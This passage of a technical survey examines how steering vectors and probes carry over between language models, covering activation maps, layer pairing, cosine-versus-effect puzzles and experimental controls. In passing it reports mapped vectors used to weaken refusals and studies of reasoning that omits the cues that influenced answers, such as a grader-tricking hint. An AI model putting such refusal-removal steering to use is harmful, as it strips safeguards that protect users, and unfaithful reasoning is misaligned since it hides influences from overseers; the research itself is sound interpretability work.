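| German | 81 | 79 | 85 | 83 |
| Spanish | 74 | 69 | 80 | 69 |
| French | 83 | 77 | 9 | 69 |
| Swedish | 69 | 48 | 79 | 31 |
| Greek | 85 | 48 | 87 | 4 |
| Hungarian | 72 | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Czech | 42 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Latvian | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Transfer usually preserves either most of a vector's effect or little of it. In the 2B model, where every language's own vector has a clear effect, the transferred vector keeps at least 83% of that effect for six languages, less than a quarter for ten, and an amount in between for the other four.

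Languages that are more common in web text transferred better, probably because the maps were poor for the rest. The maps' training text is overwhelmingly English, so activations hardly vary along the direction that separates Latvian from English, and errors in mapping that direction have little effect on the fit. The models clearly represent these languages, since the 2B model's own vectors produce Hungarian 72% of the time and Latvian 50%. "Neutral" training text therefore still has to contain some variation in the property, even if that variation isn't labeled.

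The 9B model's own vectors almost completely fail for nine languages, including French, Italian and Dutch, although the carried vectors work well for several of them. The nine are consecutive in alphabetical order of language code, from French to Romanian, so I suspect a technical fault in part of the experiment. These failures also distort the summary score, which divides the carried vector's result by that of the model's own vector and caps the ratio at 1. Romanian counts as a complete success because the carried vector produced what seems to be a single Romanian reply, while the model's own vector produced none.

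Chen and colleagues got weaker results with vectors for following formatting instructions in chat models. They suspect the cause is the chat template, whose special markers don't occur in web text. The vectors came from the last token of the prompt, where the activation depends heavily on those markers.

**Output vectors.** Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, fitted their map to vectors from the models' output matrices, without running the models on any text. An output matrix has one vector for each token, and models from one family usually share a vocabulary, so each token gives a pair of vectors, one from each model. Lee and colleagues used 100,000 tokens and fitted a matrix by least squares, with no offset.

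The map should work near the output, where adding a token's vector directly raises that token's score. It is less clear why it should work at a middle layer. Lee and colleagues point out that skip connections carry an added vector towards the output. All the layers of a model also share one set of coordinates, so the method doesn't need to match layers between the models to fit the map, although the researcher still has to choose where to add the vector.

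Vectors for the seven behaviours studied by Panickssery and colleagues were mapped from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters into the 8-billion-parameter model. In most cases, changing the steering strength affected the probability of the intended answer much as it did with the 8B model's own vector. In GPT-2 models of four sizes, mapped vectors usually reduced toxic text about as well as the receiving model's own vectors.

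The method depends on token vectors being arranged similarly in the two models. To test this, Lee and colleagues computed the cosines between the vectors of 20,000 tokens in each model and compared them across models. The cosines matched closely for output vectors in the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families but poorly in Gemma 2. The larger Llama 3 models have separate input and output vectors, and the cosines for their input vectors also matched poorly, so the input vectors wouldn't be a safe substitute for the output vectors.

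### Which layers to pair

A map fitted on activations connects one layer of A to one layer of B, and the simplest way to choose the pair is to match relative depth. If A has 32 layers and B has 16, layer 8 of B goes with layer 16 of A. Sadeghi and Becker chose layers this way at about 0.44 of the depth, using layer 14 of 32 in Llama and Qwen and layer 21 of 48 in Gemma. Another option is to match distance from the output, which would pair layer 8 of B with layer 24 of A.

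Chen and colleagues instead fixed a layer in the smaller model and searched the larger one for the layer whose activations correlated best with that layer's after a linear transformation. In the Gemma models, the two layers were at nearly equal relative depths, 0.77 and 0.79. Bello and colleagues say they pair layers at similar relative depths, but their listed settings pair layer 20 of the 2B model with layer 20 of the 9B model, at relative depths of 0.77 and 0.48. The refusal vector still worked, so the depths may not need to match exactly.

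Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, learn the pairing from data. For each layer l of B, their method first mixes all the layers of A:

mixed activation for layer l = Σⱼ aₗⱼ h_A(j)

Here h_A(j) is A's activation at layer j, and the weights aₗⱼ are positive and sum to 1 for each l. A small attention network computes the weights from A's activations, so they can vary by prompt. A matrix and a small non-linear network, both shared across all layers, then convert the mixture from A's width to B's. Training adjusts the attention network and this conversion together.

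The experiment used seven chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and a separate map for each of the 42 ordered pairs. Each map was trained on last-token activations from LIMA, a set of about 1,000 varied conversations, and tested on 300 other prompts. For a map from model A to model B, recall is the share of prompts whose mapped activation is closer to B's real activation for that prompt than to B's activation for any other. Precision is the share of prompts for which B's real activation is closer to the mapped activation for that prompt than to any other mapped activation. With 300 prompts, guessing would score about 0.003.

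| Models | Recall, equal depth | Recall, learned layers | Precision, equal depth | Precision, learned layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar size | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Larger to smaller | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Smaller to larger | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

The equal-depth version uses the same second part and the same training, so the improvement comes from learning which layers to combine. The improvement was largest between models from different families. The learned weights mostly match layers by relative depth, but each layer of B combines several neighbouring layers of A.

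Keeping only the strongest layer of A for each layer of B made retrieval much worse. Sudakov and colleagues appear to have removed the other layers after training, when the rest of the map had already adapted to mixtures of layers. If so, the result exaggerates the need for many layers. The table's equal-depth columns are a fairer test of a one-to-one pairing, and the loss there is moderate.

Command-V, a transfer method from Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026), also pairs layers by relative depth, but fits a separate linear regression for each pair. Its recall was only 0.54 to 0.63 in the comparison by Sudakov and colleagues. In two of the three groups, the gap between its recall and the equal-depth column is at least as large as the gain from learned layers, so a better map between the two streams may matter as much as better layer pairing.

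Good retrieval doesn't guarantee that a map is useful. When Sudakov and colleagues replaced equal-depth layers with learned ones, the overlap between the five most likely next tokens rose by only about 0.01. They also tested a method based on optimal transport. Its recall was 0.03 to 0.04, but it transferred probes that detect wrong answers nearly as well as the equal-depth method did, scoring 0.64 to 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. The learned map scored highest, at 0.66 to 0.69.

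This map is non-linear, so there is no matrix M by which to multiply the steering vector v. Instead, the researcher maps the receiving model's activation into the source model's stream, adds the vector there, maps the resulting change back and injects it. The injected vector therefore depends on the prompt. Sudakov and colleagues used this procedure to weaken refusals, and on all three test sets it worked better with the learned map than with any other alignment method they tried.

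### How much survives the mapping

Sadeghi and Becker compare probes and steering vectors in the same models, with each kind of direction carried by its proper rule. They score a probe by its AUROC, which is the chance that a random text with the property gets a higher score than a random text without it. Guessing gives 0.5, so the share that a carried probe keeps is

(AUROC of carried probe − 0.5) / (AUROC of B's own probe − 0.5)

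For steering, the share is the effect of the carried difference-in-means vector divided by the effect of B's own vector. The table gives both as percentages.

| Carried | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama to Qwen | 81 | 64 | 89 | 93 |
| Llama to Gemma | 89 | 44 | 86 | 72 |
| Qwen to Llama | 83 | 54 | 91 | 65 |
| Qwen to Gemma | 88 | 53 | 91 | 70 |
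| Gemma to Llama | 91 | 62 | 91 | 70 |
| Gemma to Qwen | 89 | 69 | 91 | 81 |

The probes keep 81% to 91% of their performance above chance. Steering keeps 44% to 93%, less than the probe in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception is sentiment from Llama to Qwen.

Sadeghi and Becker set rules in advance for classifying these results. At least 80% counts as strong sharing between two models, and less than 50% as weak. One case shares only the probe, two share both the probe and steering, and the other nine are inconclusive, mostly because steering fell between the two thresholds. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the difference between probes and steering as a tendency. The 12 cases also come from just three models, so a peculiarity of Gemma would affect eight of them.

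The two percentages measure different things, and AUROC makes the carried probes look better than they are. Suppose B's own probe has an AUROC of 0.97 and the carried one 0.90. By the formula above, the carried probe keeps 0.40/0.47 = 85%. But if the scores follow bell curves, the distance between the two groups of texts, measured by d′, falls from 2.66 to 1.81, so the probe keeps only 68%. Measured by d′, the carried probes keep 65% to 79% and beat steering in nine cases instead of 11, still including all six truthfulness cases.

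The same pattern held for a third property. Sadeghi and Becker built vectors that make a model say it doesn't know the answer to a factual question. On questions where the receiving model's wrong answers varied from one attempt to the next, the carried vectors had 30% to 79% of the effect of that model's own vectors. The carried probes kept 89% to 96% of their AUROC above chance.

It isn't clear whether steering transfers less well because the models differ or because the maps are imperfect. On new neutral text, the maps predict 48% to 70% of the variation in B's activations, but on the truthfulness and sentiment texts they predict only 13% to 47%. The maps fit better for sentiment, which also transfers better, and this suggests that imperfect maps are part of the cause. For truthfulness, however, the two maps into Gemma fit best but give the weakest steering. If a few coordinates account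 for most of the variation in Gemma's activations, a map could predict most of that variation and still miss the small differences that matter for steering.

A carried vector can also have a larger effect than the receiving model's own difference-in-means vector. Sadeghi and Becker carried a direction that lies between the difference in means and the best detector. For sentiment in Qwen, the carried direction had 110% of the effect of Qwen's own vector when it came from Llama and 120% when it came from Gemma.

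### Checking that the map did not create the effect

A mapped vector might change behaviour for reasons unrelated to what it meant in model A. The first to rule out is that the map learned the behaviour itself, which can happen if the researcher fits it on the same examples that define the steering vector. Bello and colleagues report that Oozeer and colleagues (2025) did this in concurrent work on steering transfer, usually with a non-linear map, and got mixed or negative results with affine maps. Sadeghi and Becker, Chen and colleagues, and Bello and colleagues all fit their maps on general text instead of examples of the properties they steer, and Lee and colleagues use no text.

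Another possibility is that any vector of the same size would have a similar effect. In the experiment on admitting ignorance, a random direction with the same side effect raised the share of "don't know" answers by 7, 9 and 1 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, while each model's own vector raised it by 44, 30 and 18. The random direction therefore had 16%, 30% and 6% of the effect of the model's own vector. The lowest result for a mapped vector was 30%, which would be clearly above the random direction's share in Llama or Gemma but not in Qwen.

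Comparing a mapped vector with random directions is also a lenient test. A fitted map's output tends to lie along directions in which B's activations vary, while a random direction mostly doesn't, so B may respond more strongly to any mapped vector, regardless of its meaning. A stricter control is a shuffled map, which is fitted after scrambling the pairing between A's activations and B's. Its vectors fall in the right region of B's stream but don't correspond correctly to A's. Sadeghi and Becker don't list a shuffled map among their controls. Their closest control is the wrong-rule test, in which vectors from Gemma lost almost all of their effect at the same side-effect budget. That is good evidence that the correct correspondence matters when the vectors come from Gemma, but the wrong rule still worked fairly well between Llama and Qwen.

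As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels of A's examples, computed difference vectors from the mislabelled texts, carried them into B and measured their cosines with B's own vector. The 95th percentile of these cosines ranged from 0.12 to 0.66 depending on the case, so a cosine of 0.5 between a carried vector and the target's own can be meaningless. The properly labelled vectors exceeded the 95th percentile in 10 of 12 cases, with cosines of 0.53 to 0.81. The other two, both sentiment vectors carried into Gemma, did not exceed it but still steered the model.

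This test only measures angles. Steering B with the mislabelled vectors would be more useful, because they pass through the same map, land in the same region of B's residual stream and differ from the real vector only in what they represent.

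## When behaviour and angles disagree

Suppose the residual stream is two numbers wide and a behaviour depends only on the first number. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) both have length 1, and adding either one has the same effect on the behaviour because it raises the first number by 0.6. Yet their cosine is 0.6·0.6 − 0.8·0.8 = −0.28, an angle of 106 degrees. The vector (0, 1) is closer in angle to (0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of 0.8, but adding it does not change the behaviour.

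A wide stream allows the same mismatch. Let g be the direction the behaviour responds to, and c the cosine between g and the target's own vector. A moved vector is certain to push the behaviour the right way only if its cosine with the target's own vector is above

√(1 − c²)

The same expression gave the share of a direction that survives ablation. For c = 0.6 the limit is 0.8, so (0, 1) is exactly at the limit. For c = 0.2 the limit is 0.98, which few moved vectors will reach. Two vectors with equal effects can also have a low cosine with each other. If each has a cosine of 0.2 with g and they are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is about 0.04.

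The two tests can disagree, as they did in Llama 2, where the layer-13 vector's effect fell steeply at depths where the cosines between layers fell only slowly. It is hard to tell whether a reported disagreement is real, because either measurement can be wrong.

### Vectors that work at low cosines

Nguyen and colleagues report one such case in their study of chain-of-thought faithfulness, meaning whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They gave three models multiple-choice questions with a cue pointing to a wrong option, such as an appeal to a Stanford professor's opinion, and counted how often the reasoning mentioned the cue. Their main vector is the difference in means between reasoning that mentions the cue and reasoning that doesn't. They scaled it to length 1, multiplied it by 5 and added it at every generated token.

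In Gemma 3 12B, the layer 3 vector from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, also makes the model mention the cue more often on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), even though its cosine with the MMLU vector is 0.04. Its cosines with the vectors from GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and from all three sets pooled are 0.15 and 0.17. The GPQA, MMLU and pooled vectors have cosines of 0.72 to 0.91 with one another.

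The cosine of two random directions in these models has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.016 to 0.020. The cosine of 0.04 is therefore close to chance, while those of 0.15 and 0.17 are small but at least seven standard deviations above chance.

The vectors' different depths matter more. The other three are from layers 15, 10 and 27, and each vector acts at its own layer. Nguyen and colleagues justify the comparison on the grounds that the residual stream is additive, so all layers share one space. That makes the coordinates comparable, but seven layers process the BBH vector before it reaches layer 10. The cosine between the MMLU vector and the shift that the BBH vector induces at layer 10 would be more informative. It could also be low, since Sinii and colleagues found nearly perpendicular shifts with trained vectors.

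Other results in the study show how much depth can matter. In Gemma 3 4B, the vectors for two other cues, a hint about how to trick the grader and an unethical insider tip, come from layers 33 and 15 respectively and have a cosine of −0.84. Nguyen and colleagues also built vectors for both cues at layer 17, using templated texts instead of the model's own reasoning, and these have a cosine of 0.91. Depth may not be the only reason for the difference, since the texts also changed. Still, the same pair of cues gave vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions in one case and nearly the same direction in the other, so a low cosine between vectors from layers 3 and 10 is weak evidence that they represent different things.

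One comparison, at the same layer (15) of Gemma 3 12B, is between difference-in-means vectors and vectors trained by gradient descent to make cue-mentioning text more likely. Their cosines for GPQA are within 0.03 of zero, yet their effects on behaviour are similar. The vectors may have little in common except a weak effect, because the difference-in-means vector for GPQA raises mentions of the cue by only 6 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9. Cosines between the MMLU vectors would be a much better test, since all the construction methods raise mentions by 24 to 28 points on MMLU.

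The case for low cosines is stronger in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), where Wang, Engels and colleagues keep the layer and model the same. In one task, they trained a vector to make Gemma 3 12B predict the outputs of a Python function that the prompts identify only by a random six-letter codename. They added the vector only at the codename, then tested whether the model could describe the function in words and in code, which the training examples never asked for.

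Five vectors trained for the same function, differing only in random seed, had low cosines with one another. The trained vectors also had low cosines with a more obvious candidate, the mean activation on the function's real name (such as "divide_by_four") minus the activation on its codename. In early layers, that difference vector also does well on the test.

The worked example suggests how this could happen. If training starts from a random vector, the components that don't affect the task receive no gradient and keep their starting values. Starting from (0.1, 0.8) and (0.1, −0.8), training that only rewards a larger first number could end at (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Starting every run from zero is an easy way to test this explanation. If the cosines stay low, several different vectors really do produce the same behaviour in the model.

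Two details limit the conclusion. The five vectors are interchangeable only if each one solves the task about equally well, so their individual accuracies matter as much as the angles. Wang and colleagues also add the vector to the MLP's output just before an extra normalisation step, which can rescale the coordinates unequally, so the angles between the changes that reach the residual stream may differ from the angles between the trained vectors.

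Difference-in-means vectors can also differ widely. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed vectors for 36 behaviours at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, using seven kinds of prompt. Some ended with the answer letter, and others used instructions or worked examples to encourage the behaviour. For the same behaviour, vectors from different kinds of prompt had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but no kind of prompt produced clearly better steering.

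Sampling noise can't explain these angles, because with 200 or more examples, two vectors from the same kind of prompt have a cosine above 0.99. Position explains part of the difference. In prompts with an answer letter, the activation is taken at that letter, while in the others it is taken one step earlier, when the model is about to write the letter.

### High cosines with little effect

The faithfulness study found the reverse for Qwen 3.5 9B. Its vectors from BBH, GPQA, MMLU and the pooled data have cosines of 0.30 to 0.64, far above chance. But steering barely changes how often the model mentions the cue on BBH or MMLU, and raises it by only about 5 points on GPQA.

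The vectors don't work on BBH or MMLU even when they come from those datasets, so this isn't a failed transfer. The vectors clearly share something, possibly the wording of the cue or the style of reasoning that mentions it. A model can represent either without acting on it. In the worked example, two vectors with a large second number would have a high cosine and no effect.

More generally, the receiving dataset predicted the effect better than the vector did. Across the three models, a vector's effect on another dataset had a correlation of 0.97 with the effect of that dataset's own vector, but only 0.22 with the vector's effect on the dataset it came from. The correlation of 0.97 is too high because both measurements share noise from using the same questions and the same unsteered answers. When Nguyen and colleagues measured the two effects on separate halves of the questions, the correlation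 fell to 0.75. For vectors moved between cues, the same check reduced the correlation from 0.87 to 0.41. Using half the questions also makes each measurement noisier, so the true correlations probably lie between the original and the reduced values.

### What angles do predict

Braun and colleagues found that angles help predict whether a vector will steer at all. The steering vector is the average of the differences from individual pairs of examples. When those differences had high cosines with the steering vector, steering had a larger effect and moved answers in the wrong direction on fewer questions. The separation measure d′, which Hundia and colleagues later used to choose layers, also predicted both outcomes.

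This makes sense, because an average of vectors that point in many directions represents few of them well. But part of the link with effect size may be mere strength. If all the differences have length L and the steering vector v is their mean, then

average cosine = ‖v‖ / L

Among differences of equal length, more scattered ones have a shorter mean. For example, (4, 3) and (4, −3) have a mean of length 4 and a cosine of 0.8 with it, while (3, 4) and (3, −4) have a mean of length 3 and a cosine of 0.6. Braun and colleagues mostly used a multiplier of 1, so behaviours with scattered differences also got a shorter push, which may partly explain why they were harder to steer. In Braun's 2025 thesis extending the study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, the easily steered behaviours also have longer individual differences, which widens the gap. The link between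 scatter and questions that steering moves the wrong way is less open to this objection, since making a small push longer shouldn't reverse its effect.

These angles describe how well the examples agree at one layer. They help predict whether a layer's own vector will work, and so whether there is any effect for a moved vector to reproduce, but not whether the moved vector will reproduce it.

Angles between different vectors can also be informative. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, found this with Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time. Kuli computed a difference-in-means vector for each of four emotions against neutral recordings, and built each vector twice, once from each half of the ten speakers, to find out how large a cosine to expect.

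The two vectors for anger had a cosine of 0.65, and anger and surprise had a cosine almost as high, at 0.60. The table shows how far the cosine between each emotion's two vectors exceeds its cosine with the nearest other emotion. It also shows how a classifier scored the steered speech when Kuli fixed the words in advance.

| Vector | Lead over nearest other emotion | Probability of intended emotion | Strongest rival |
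|---|---|---|---|
| Sad | 0.58 | 0.65 | happy, 0.04 |
| Angry | 0.05 | 0.18 | happy, 0.33 |
| Surprise | 0.01–0.05 | 0.14 | happy, 0.46 |
| Happy | 0.01 | 0.48 | surprise, 0.28 |

The sadness vector is well separated from the others and steers well, while the anger and surprise vectors mostly make the speech sound happy. The angles explain why the anger, surprise and happy vectors act alike, but not why the result sounds happy rather than angry. The happy vector works fairly well even though it has the smallest lead.

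Kuli then changed the angles directly. Removing half of each vector's component along the direction that the emotions share raised the probability of anger from 0.18 to 0.29 and lowered that of happiness, the competing emotion, from 0.33 to 0.16. Kuli added all the vectors at the same length, so the improvement didn't come from stronger steering. Removing the whole component reduced the probability of anger to 0.02, so the shared part is also needed to make the speech sound angry. For surprise, removing any of the shared component made steering worse.

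Part of the shortfall comes from Moshi's audio output rather than the vectors. When Kuli passed real angry recordings through that output, the recordings kept only 40% of their anger score. The model can't produce some of the sound that the classifier associates with anger, whatever vector is added.

A transfer experiment can easily include a baseline like the one from separate speakers, by computing the target's own vector from each half of the examples and comparing the two. If their cosine is 0.65, a moved vector with a cosine of 0.60 to the target's own is nearly as close as it could be. If their cosine is 0.99, the same 0.60 means the moved vector really differs.

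### Why angle and effect come apart

One reason is that many vectors can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can therefore never reveal a unique steering vector. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that gives the change in the next-token scores for a small change in the stream. Adding αv changes the scores by about αJv. If n is a vector with Jn = 0, then

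J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect. Any multiple of n can take its place, which gives infinitely many equivalent vectors with different angles to v.

The algebra is right, but J changes with the prompt, so n would have to satisfy Jn = 0 for every prompt. J also has far more rows than columns, one row per possible token, so there may be no such n. In practice, Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on directions that have almost no effect, and they estimate how many exist from the directions in which activations vary. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found noticeable variation in only about 60 of 4,096 directions. But they used 200 prompts, and 200 activations can vary in at most 199 directions. Pushing along a direction can also have a large effect even if activations rarely vary in it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they haven't formally shown that the directions with little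 variation are the same as those with almost no effect.

Their experiments support a weaker claim. For five traits, including formality and politeness, they compared the difference-in-means vector with the first principal component of the same activations, the direction of greatest variation. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, yet the average trait scores of the steered texts differed by at most 0.25 standard deviations. This small difference is informative only if both vectors clearly change the score relative to unsteered text, because two vectors with no effect would also produce similar scores.

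They also added random perpendicular vectors to the steering vector. Most of these changed the trait scores little, but the next-token scores changed a lot. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved the next-token scores 85% to 105% as far as the steering vector had in Qwen, and 54% to 84% as far in Llama.

Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which the perpendicular addition changes the output 27% to 53% less than replacing the steering vector with a random vector does. Geometry explains much of this difference. The perpendicular addition has length L, while two perpendicular vectors of length L are √2·L apart. If the output were equally sensitive in every direction, the ratio of the first change to the second would be 1/√2 = 0.71. Qwen's five ratios lie between 0.67 and 0.73.

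In a further test on new topics and genres, the difference in trait scores on the original kind of prompt reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifiers. But noise increases the standard deviation they divide by, so it should make the figure smaller.

The experiments therefore show that vectors with quite different effects on the output can have similar effects on one trait score. This is enough to explain why transfer can succeed at low cosines. It also means a moved vector may match the target's own vector on the measured behaviour but differ in all its other effects on the text.

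Behaviour and angles can also disagree because activations vary more in some directions than in others, and a few high-variance coordinates can dominate a cosine. Measuring each coordinate in its own standard deviations would remove that dominance, but neither version is right in general, because a vector's effect depends on how strongly the later layers respond to each coordinate.

Uneven variation also separates the best direction for detecting a property from the best one for steering it. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions of the form

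(Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how much the activations vary within each group of examples, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the direction is simply that of Δμ. When λ is small, the formula reduces the weight of directions in which each group varies a lot.

Suppose Δμ = (1, 1), with a variance of 1 in the first number and 9 in the second. For λ = 0 the direction is (1, 0.11), because the second number is noisy and helps little in telling which group a text belongs to. This direction separates the groups better than Δμ, with a d′ of 1.05 compared with 0.63. But suppose the behaviour depends on the second number. When both directions are scaled to length 1, adding Δμ raises that number by 0.71 and adding the λ = 0 direction raises it by only 0.11, although the cosine between them is 0.78.

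Sadeghi and Becker tested the whole range of λ for truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the best steering direction was closer to the difference in means than the best detecting direction was. This result applies to directions from this formula, and classifiers trained in other ways may behave differently. The exact best direction for steering was less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the difference in means by 27% to 56% at the same level of side effects, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the steering and detection texts matched.

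High detection accuracy is a poor guide to whether a vector will steer. In the faithfulness study, detection accuracy in Gemma 3 12B was highest for the grader cue, where steering added only 1 point, and slightly lower for the unethical tip, where it added 18.

### How the behavioural test can mislead

So far, the effect on behaviour has been the standard for judging the angle. That effect can also mislead, most easily when the steering is too strong. Kuli's vectors, with relative strengths of 30%, 22% and 7% at three layers, made the speech much harder to understand. A transcription program's word error rate rose from 24% to 51% with the sad vector and to 72% with the surprise vector.

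Kuli also added four random vectors of the same length, which barely changed the emotion scores, so length alone doesn't explain the effect. But the random vectors hardly damaged the speech either, with word error rates between 21% and 29%, so this control doesn't show how equally damaged speech would score. Testing that would require random vectors strong enough to cause the same rate of word errors.

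The faithfulness study has the opposite problem, because the vector it adds is surprisingly small. The variances that Sadeghi and Becker report for Gemma 3 12B imply that activations within one group of texts typically lie about 4,000 to 5,000 from the group's mean. A vector of length 5 is about a thousandth of that distance. Activations at layers 3 and 10 may vary less, but the effect of the MMLU vector hardly depends on its strength. The vector adds 28, 26 and 28 points at coefficients of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. The effect also doesn't depend much on how the vector was built or which dataset it came from.

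An effect that stays the same whatever the vector's strength, direction and source may not come from the vector. A tiny disturbance can change one word and, as a result, the reasoning that follows. That alone should add and remove mentions of the cue about equally often, but on MMLU steering added them in 29% of cases and removed them in 3%. The cause therefore seems more systematic, though it could be common to any steered run. Testing random vectors, which Nguyen and colleagues do not list among their experiments, would help settle this, as would checking that the steering code reproduces the unsteered text when the coefficient is 0. Until then, the layer-3 vector's success on MMLU is weak evidence that two different directions produce the same behaviour.

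A vector can also succeed by promoting a few words. In experiments by Sinii and colleagues, most of the gain from Qwen's last-layer vector came from the word "To". Two perpendicular vectors could easily promote the same word. This can't explain Kuli's speech results, because the sentences are fixed and only the delivery can change. A text model needs a different control, such as putting the promoted word into the prompt without the vector.

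Lenient scoring produces similar mistakes. In the faithfulness study, a vector succeeds if the reasoning mentions the cue, whether or not the cue influenced the answer. On GPQA, the Gemma 3 12B vector raised mentions from 55% to 62%, but among answers that followed the cue, the share whose reasoning omitted it fell only from 39% to 37%. Most of the new mentions therefore came in answers that hadn't followed the cue. On MMLU, that share fell from 31% to 5%, much closer to what the researchers wanted. Someone comparing only mentions would count both results as the same kind of success.

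The choice of reference matters as well. Kuli's steered speech scored 0.65 for sadness, or 145% of what real sad speech scored. The classifier tends to score silence as sadness, so Kuli dropped generated clips with less than 1.5 seconds of voice, but didn't apply this filter to the real speech. Another set of real sad recordings that did go through the filter scored 0.72, and the steered speech reaches 90% of that. No people listened to the clips, so these results all depend on one classifier.

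Reversals, where steering makes an answer worse, are the easiest problem to miss. With the GPQA vector in Gemma 3 12B, 22% of all answers began to mention the cue and 16% stopped mentioning it, a net gain of 6 points. A researcher who looked only at the 45% of answers that hadn't mentioned the cue would find that steering fixed about half of them, but would miss that it removed the mention from about 29% of the rest. Nguyen and colleagues therefore report the net change.

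An average can hide which questions steering helps and which it harms, even when the researcher counts the reversals. Braun and colleagues found that steering moved about a third of all questions the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% for individual behaviours. Braun's thesis also compares vectors made from different kinds of prompt. Their effects are strongly correlated across the 36 behaviours, often above 0.8, so they tend to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. The correlations across individual questions are much more mixed, and some are negative. Two vectors with equal averages may therefore help on different questions. If each improves 40 questions out of 100 and harms 10, both have a net gain of 30, but the improved questions may barely overlap.

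### What each combination of results supports

The table assumes the researcher has compared the vectors at the same level of side effects, included random vectors and counted reversals. "Works" means the moved vector has about the same effect as the target's own vector.

| Target's own vector | Cosine with moved vector | Moved vector | Supported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | any | no effect | None about transfer, because there was no effect to reproduce |
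| No effect | any | clear effect | The target responds to steering, and its own vector is a poor one |
| Clear effect | high | works | The moved vector is a usable substitute, probably through what the two share |
| Clear effect | high | fails | What the two vectors share is not enough to cause the behaviour |
| Clear effect | low | works | More than one direction can cause the behaviour at the target |
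| Clear effect | low | fails | This vector doesn't transfer as it stands, though another layer, position or map might help |

A cosine is "high" or "low" relative to the cosine between two versions of the target's own vector, each built from a separate half of the examples. Vectors built from shuffled labels are also worth checking, since they reached cosines as high as 0.66 in the mapping experiments. None of the rows shows that two vectors work by the same mechanism. Showing this would take evidence from inside the network, such as both vectors causing similar shifts at later layers, or at least evidence that they affect answers to the same individual questions.

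When the tests disagree, the researcher can split the moved vector into its component along the target's own vector and the perpendicular remainder, then add each part separately without rescaling it. In the worked example, the target's own vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the moved one is (0.6, −0.8), so the component is (−0.168, −0.224) and the remainder is (0.768, −0.576). The component lowers the behaviour by 0.168 and the remainder raises it by 0.768, so the entire benefit comes from the remainder. For the moved vector (0, 1), the parts are (0.48, 0.64) and (−0.48, 0.36), and their effects cancel. In a real model the two effects won't add up exactly to the moved vector's total effect, but with small pushes they should come close enough to show which part matters.
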